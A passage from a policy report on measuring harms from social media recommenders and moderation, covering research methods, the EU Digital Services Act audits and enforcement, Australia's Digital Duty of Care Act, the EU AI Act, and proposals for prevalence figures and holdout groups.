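Manipulation is a more serious concern, especially in moderation. If spammers know that a filter acts on scores above 0.9 and can estimate their own score, they can edit a message until it scores 0.89. Publishing ranking weights also changes behaviour, as the marketing advice that followed X's August release showed. Whether this does harm depends on what the weights reward. Creators who learn that reports lower a post's ranking might post less abuse, while others might organize false reports against their opponents.

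Secrecy also puts honest users at a disadvantage, because spammers with thousands of accounts can learn a filter's limits by trial and error, while a user with one account can't. Most spammers would learn little from definitions and overall error rates, although they could use error rates for each language to find where enforcement is weakest. Platforms could reasonably publish definitions, overall error rates and ranking weights, and share exact moderation thresholds and detailed error rates only with approved researchers, who have some legal rights to such data in the EU.

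Hilbert and colleagues argue that regulators don't need to understand an algorithm to measure its risks, just as they can link a soft drink to obesity without knowing its recipe. This is a good argument for testing what users see. But cans of a soft drink are much the same, while a feed differs from person to person and can change overnight. Fixing a harmful feed also requires knowing which part to change.

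### Experiments on open platforms

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds, moderation services and apps that people can use with their ordinary accounts. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues argue in *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) that researchers can therefore run live experiments without a company's permission. They cite early studies that tested alternative feeds during major political events and changed an app to reduce emotional manipulation.

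Unlike a browser extension, a feed that researchers build on Bluesky can draw on public posts from across the network, and it works on phones. The researchers also write the ranking code themselves, so they know exactly what they changed.

Finding enough participants may be difficult. By the rule of thumb used for platforms' own tests, an experiment would need about 22,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, the average reduction in polarization that Stray and colleagues found. The results would also describe only people who chose Bluesky and agreed to try a new feed. They could show that a ranking affects those people, but not that TikTok or Facebook uses a similar one.

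### Exposure, cause and mechanism

| Method | Exposure | Cause | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | What the researchers' accounts saw | Yes, by comparing matched accounts | Rarely |
| Donated data | What volunteers saw or opened | Rarely | No |
| Ad libraries | Which ads ran, and roughly who saw them | No | No |
| Purchased ads | Who saw the researchers' ads | Yes, by comparing matched ads | Sometimes |
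| Released code | No | No | Partly, if the code is live |
| Open-platform experiments | What participants saw | Yes, including effects on people | Yes, for the researchers' own system |

Test accounts and records from real users have given similar results on X's political leaning. Morosini and colleagues' test accounts saw 23% more right-leaning posts in "For You" than in the chronological feed. In Gauthier and colleagues' study of real users a year earlier, conservative posts were about 17% more common in the ranked feed. The two studies classified posts differently, but their similar results make it less likely that the skew comes from GPT-4o's behavior.

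Neither study shows which part of X's system favours those posts. The cause could be the search for candidates, the ranking model, the weights, or simply that the posts attract more replies.

Even full access to a recommender would not make it obvious why an item was left out. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a film recommender with nine ways of finding candidates and asked why one user's top ten did not include *Mary Poppins*. Switching off one method, A, which had never suggested the film, made no difference. Switching off three others, B, C and D, also left the film out. But when the researchers switched off A as well, *Mary Poppins* rose to sixth place, because A had been supporting rival films.

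Across about 259,000 such cases on three datasets, switching off one part at a time identified at most 7.5% of the parts responsible in this sense. To explain X's skew, researchers would therefore have to rerun its whole pipeline with different combinations of parts switched off, using production models and data that X has not released.

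## What do laws require platforms to measure and disclose?

A law can require platforms to share some of the information that outside researchers can't get for themselves. The main example is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission enforces them. The law lists the kinds of risk these platforms must consider but mostly leaves them to decide what to measure.

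### What the DSA's duties give an evaluator

Under Article 34, a platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) lists four groups of risks: the spread of illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on democracy and public security; and effects on public health, minors, mental well-being and gender-based violence. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks it finds, for example by testing and changing its recommender. Under Article 37, the platform then pays an outside firm to audit its compliance. The platform later publishes the risk assessment and the audit report, but can remove confidential parts.

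Throughout the year, platforms must also explain the main parameters of their recommenders (Article 27), offer a version that doesn't use profiling (Article 38) and give approved researchers access to data (Article 40).

| Duty | What an evaluator can use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation (34, 35) | The company's own account of harms, their causes and its remedies | Agreed measures, so two platforms or two years may not be comparable |
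| Independent audit (37) | An outside opinion on whether the platform complied | Often the tests and data behind the opinion |
| Main ranking parameters (27) | The signals that matter most, and why | The trained models and usually the exact weights |
| Option without profiling (38) | A second feed to compare with the personalized one | A fair comparison between users, because they choose their own feed |
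| Researcher data access (40) | The platform's own records | Experiments that the platform never ran |

Researchers can avoid the problem with Article 38 by randomly assigning test accounts or paid volunteers to the two feeds, much as Gauthier and colleagues did on X.

A risk such as harm to "mental well-being" is too vague to test directly. Meßmer and Degeling suggest turning it into a scenario that names the person affected, the harm and the part of the platform involved. In their example, a young adult in a personal crisis receives too much content about self-harm in a recommended timeline. An auditor could then count the self-harm posts that accounts fitting this description receive in a week, and another auditor could repeat the count.

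Meßmer and Degeling warned that without clear guidance, platforms could engage in "audit-washing", using audits to make their practices look legitimate. The Commission has since adopted audit rules that require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but don't set thresholds for how much is enough.

### What the first audits checked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four audit reports from the first round, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and another, KPMG, audited TikTok.

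| Question | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do users' settings change their recommendations? | EY compared results before and after a change, but didn't report how much they differed | EY confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to reach | KPMG couldn't get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Does the platform know which users are minors? | EY reported "reasonable accuracy" without a method or figures | EY accepted the age that users had stated | KPMG gave no opinion because of an open Commission case |
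| Does ad targeting avoid sensitive data? | Advertisers can't select sensitive categories | Advertisers are contractually responsible for the data they use | Software blocks ads with banned keywords |

The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical, although the two services have different users. Confirming that a setting exists also doesn't show that it works. Facebook would still pass EY's check if a user switched off personalization and kept getting much the same posts.

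KPMG, which audited TikTok, was more open than other auditors about what it couldn't verify, and it gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted such limits. The other platforms passed despite similar gaps in the evidence. Someone comparing audit results could therefore wrongly conclude that a platform is less safe because its auditor was more candid.

The checks on ads covered what advertisers can select, but not ad delivery, which can be skewed even when the targeting is neutral. For instance, banning advertisers from selecting people by religion doesn't stop a model from identifying much the same people through their behaviour.

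Solarova and colleagues trace these weaknesses to methods developed for financial reporting. Auditors inspect documents, interview staff, watch a procedure and sometimes repeat it. If an invoice approval process works today, it will probably work tomorrow, but a platform may retrain its recommender overnight. Information from the platform can also be wrong. An earlier study found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

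The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may describe better tests. Auditors may also have improved since the first round. Solarova and colleagues recommend that audits include simulated users, whose feeds and ads auditors can observe directly. They note that auditors may depend financially on the platforms they audit, and mention rotating audit firms or funding auditors publicly as possible remedies.

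### Access to platforms' data

Article 40 lets researchers ask a platform for access to information that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply through a national regulator for data that only the platform holds. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study a systemic risk. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

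The EU's rules list users' exposure histories and A/B test results as examples of data that researchers may request. A team studying eating disorders could ask how many dieting videos the most exposed 1% of teenagers received each week, and whether any ranking test had changed that number. The answers would provide evidence that test accounts and data donations can't. But Article 40 covers only existing data, so researchers can't use it to make a platform run a new experiment.

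Researchers' access to public data has already caused disputes. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. On 5 December it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA, partly because of similar obstacles for researchers. The other grounds were an ad library that was hard to use and the blue checkmark, which the Commission considered deceptive because users could buy it without X meaningfully verifying who they were.

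None of these grounds required the Commission to show how X's ranking affected anyone. It is easier to prove that an ad library doesn't work than that a feed has harmed people, which may be one reason the first fine concerned transparency.

X and Elon Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US government applied to support them in September 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

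### EU cases on addictive design, rabbit holes and Grok

The Commission has also begun to examine the effects of feeds. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the DSA, partly because infinite scroll can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, noted that ByteDance had reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

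The Commission criticized TikTok for leaving signs of compulsive use out of its risk assessment, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok could calculate both from its own logs. High figures wouldn't prove addiction, but the company could test whether they fell when it removed infinite scroll for a random group of users.

In November 2026, the European Commission issued a second preliminary finding, on the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission was concerned that young people and vulnerable adults repeatedly receive content that can harm their mental health. TikTok may keep recommending weight-loss videos after a user taps "Not interested" on one, according to *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* (Loupia, 2026).

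Dittmer (2026) wrote in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the finding closely matched two Amnesty International studies, which documented how children who engaged with mental health videos could end up with feeds of depressive and suicidal content. Those studies and the TikTok test accounts in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* show that such feeds can occur, but not how many people have them.

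The Commission must decide whether TikTok adequately assessed and reduced the risk, and it doesn't have to prove that TikTok made a particular teenager ill. TikTok can still respond to both findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

In January 2026, after people had used X's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its service. It also extended an older case to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok. A risk assessment from before the launch would be the most useful document for an evaluator, who could compare its predictions with what happened.

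### What US courts have brought out

In the United States, lawsuits have produced much of the evidence about minors. A California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had designed platforms dangerous for young people, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). Meta settled with US states in August.

A verdict establishes legal responsibility but doesn't measure how common a harm is. The internal documents that emerged through litigation, such as Instagram's survey of bad experiences and the account of Project Mercury, are more useful to an evaluator. But they cover only research that companies chose to do, and much of it is years old. Lawsuits may also discourage companies from doing such research, since they could have to hand over damaging results. A legal duty to measure harm would give companies less choice about whether to do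 it.

### Australia's duty of care

On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens. The maximum fine is 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Users can also sue companies directly.

Platforms must write a risk assessment every year, as Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reported. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), set out what this would involve. Parliament later amended the bill, so some details may differ. Under the draft, a platform would have to:

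- assess the likelihood and severity of each foreseeable risk, and identify the design features behind it
- record how well it expects each safety measure to work, and why
- repeat the assessment before any change that could create new risks
- keep each assessment for six years and give it to the eSafety Commissioner on request.

The requirement to record expectations could be especially useful. Under it, the Chinese app that boosted bedtime reminders would have had to write down how far it expected late-night use to fall. When use instead rose by nearly 15% in its experiment, a regulator could have seen that the measure had failed.

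The draft also let the Commissioner choose the metrics for these assessments, demand reports on a platform's performance against set benchmarks, and publish the reports. With those powers, the Commissioner could ask for prevalence figures without a new law. Approved researchers at Australian universities could get data under rules still to be written. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that the bill also covered "sock puppet identities", or test accounts.

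The draft defined a safe online environment mainly as protection from harmful content and conduct. UTS (2026) argued that the draft was therefore unlikely in practice to cover risks to elections, media freedom or free expression, which the DSA covers.

### The right to leave the ranked feed

The Australian law also lets users opt out of algorithmic feeds. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) describes a notification that asks new and existing users to choose whether their default feed has personalized recommendations or shows only the friends and creators they follow. Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) reports that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off by default.

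It is hard to predict how many people will opt out. The eSafety Commissioner notes that platforms often don't publish how many users choose chronological feeds, and that people who try them often switch back. The Commissioner also cites a British survey in which only 26% of users had ever used content controls.

The notification could provide good evidence if platforms sent it to a random half of users a few months before the rest. Researchers could then compare everyone who had received it with everyone still waiting. Comparing people who opted out with those who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. The randomized comparison would need a large sample, however. Suppose 20% of notified users opt out, and doing so improves their well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. The average for all notified users then rises by 0.01 standard deviations, and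 by the earlier rule of thumb the test needs 160,000 survey answers in each group.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act adds little to the DSA here. The AI Act's most demanding testing and documentation duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which doesn't include ranking social media posts or moderating them. The European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large social media platforms, but lawmakers left them out of the final text.

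Job ads may be an exception, because the list includes AI intended for recruitment, in particular for placing targeted job ads. A tool built for recruiters would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether a general ad delivery system like Meta's does when it delivers a job ad.

The Act also bans AI that manipulates people or exploits vulnerabilities such as their age, if it distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This could apply to a feed, but a regulator would need evidence of both the distortion and the harm, which is harder to get than evidence of a poor risk assessment.

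Developers of general-purpose models such as Grok have separate duties under the Act. But when a very large platform builds such a model into its service, the Act largely relies on the DSA to manage the risks.

### Should the law require prevalence figures and holdouts?

The DSA doesn't require platforms to publish prevalence or keep holdout groups. The case for requiring both is that the public can't otherwise tell how much harmful content people see, or how much of it is due to the platform's choices. Companies can keep these figures private, as Pinterest does, or publish only the favourable ones.

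Critics worry about the bill's effect on free expression. The US ambassador to Australia said that vague definitions of harm, backed by large fines, would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) also objected to broad definitions and said the bill threatened encryption and invited frivolous lawsuits. The eSafety Commissioner rejected a warning that the bill would chill free speech (iTnews, *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*).

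A platform can publish a prevalence figure without removing anything, but pressure to lower the figure could lead it to remove more posts. In the earlier example of a billion posts, lowering the threshold caught more violations but also millions more harmless posts. A law that required prevalence figures should therefore also require an estimate of wrongful removals, so that a platform couldn't lower prevalence without disclosing any rise in wrongful removals.

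A company could also comply without making its platform safer, since narrowing its definition of a violation would lower its reported prevalence. An outside body could guard against this by relabelling part of each sample under a fixed definition. Privacy is a smaller problem when measuring prevalence, because this requires a sample of viewed posts but not the viewers' names. Finding the most exposed teenagers requires records of individuals, though the platform could keep those to itself and publish only totals.

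Pinterest already estimates prevalence every day, so other large platforms could probably afford to do the same, but a small forum might not. The Australian Government's *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* describes a proposal to match duties to a service's reach and risk, which would allow lighter rules for small services.

A law requiring holdouts is harder to justify if it applies to every platform. In the earlier example, detecting the total rise in harm from twenty launches took about 3.3 million people in each of two equal groups. A platform with 45 million users could use a smaller holdout, of about 1.7 million people or 4% of the total, if it compared them with all its other users. That is feasible for the largest services, though a holdout still wouldn't show how creators respond to a ranking.

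A law could protect people in a holdout by requiring platforms to give everyone security fixes and moderation improvements, and to withhold only ranking changes. It could also let a platform end a holdout early if the older system proved clearly more harmful.

In the United States, such rules could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. The Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that this protection can cover a platform's choices about what to include in a feed. The same year, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Requirements to publish the prevalence of content in those categories could face a similar challenge, so the EU and Australia are more likely to try them first.
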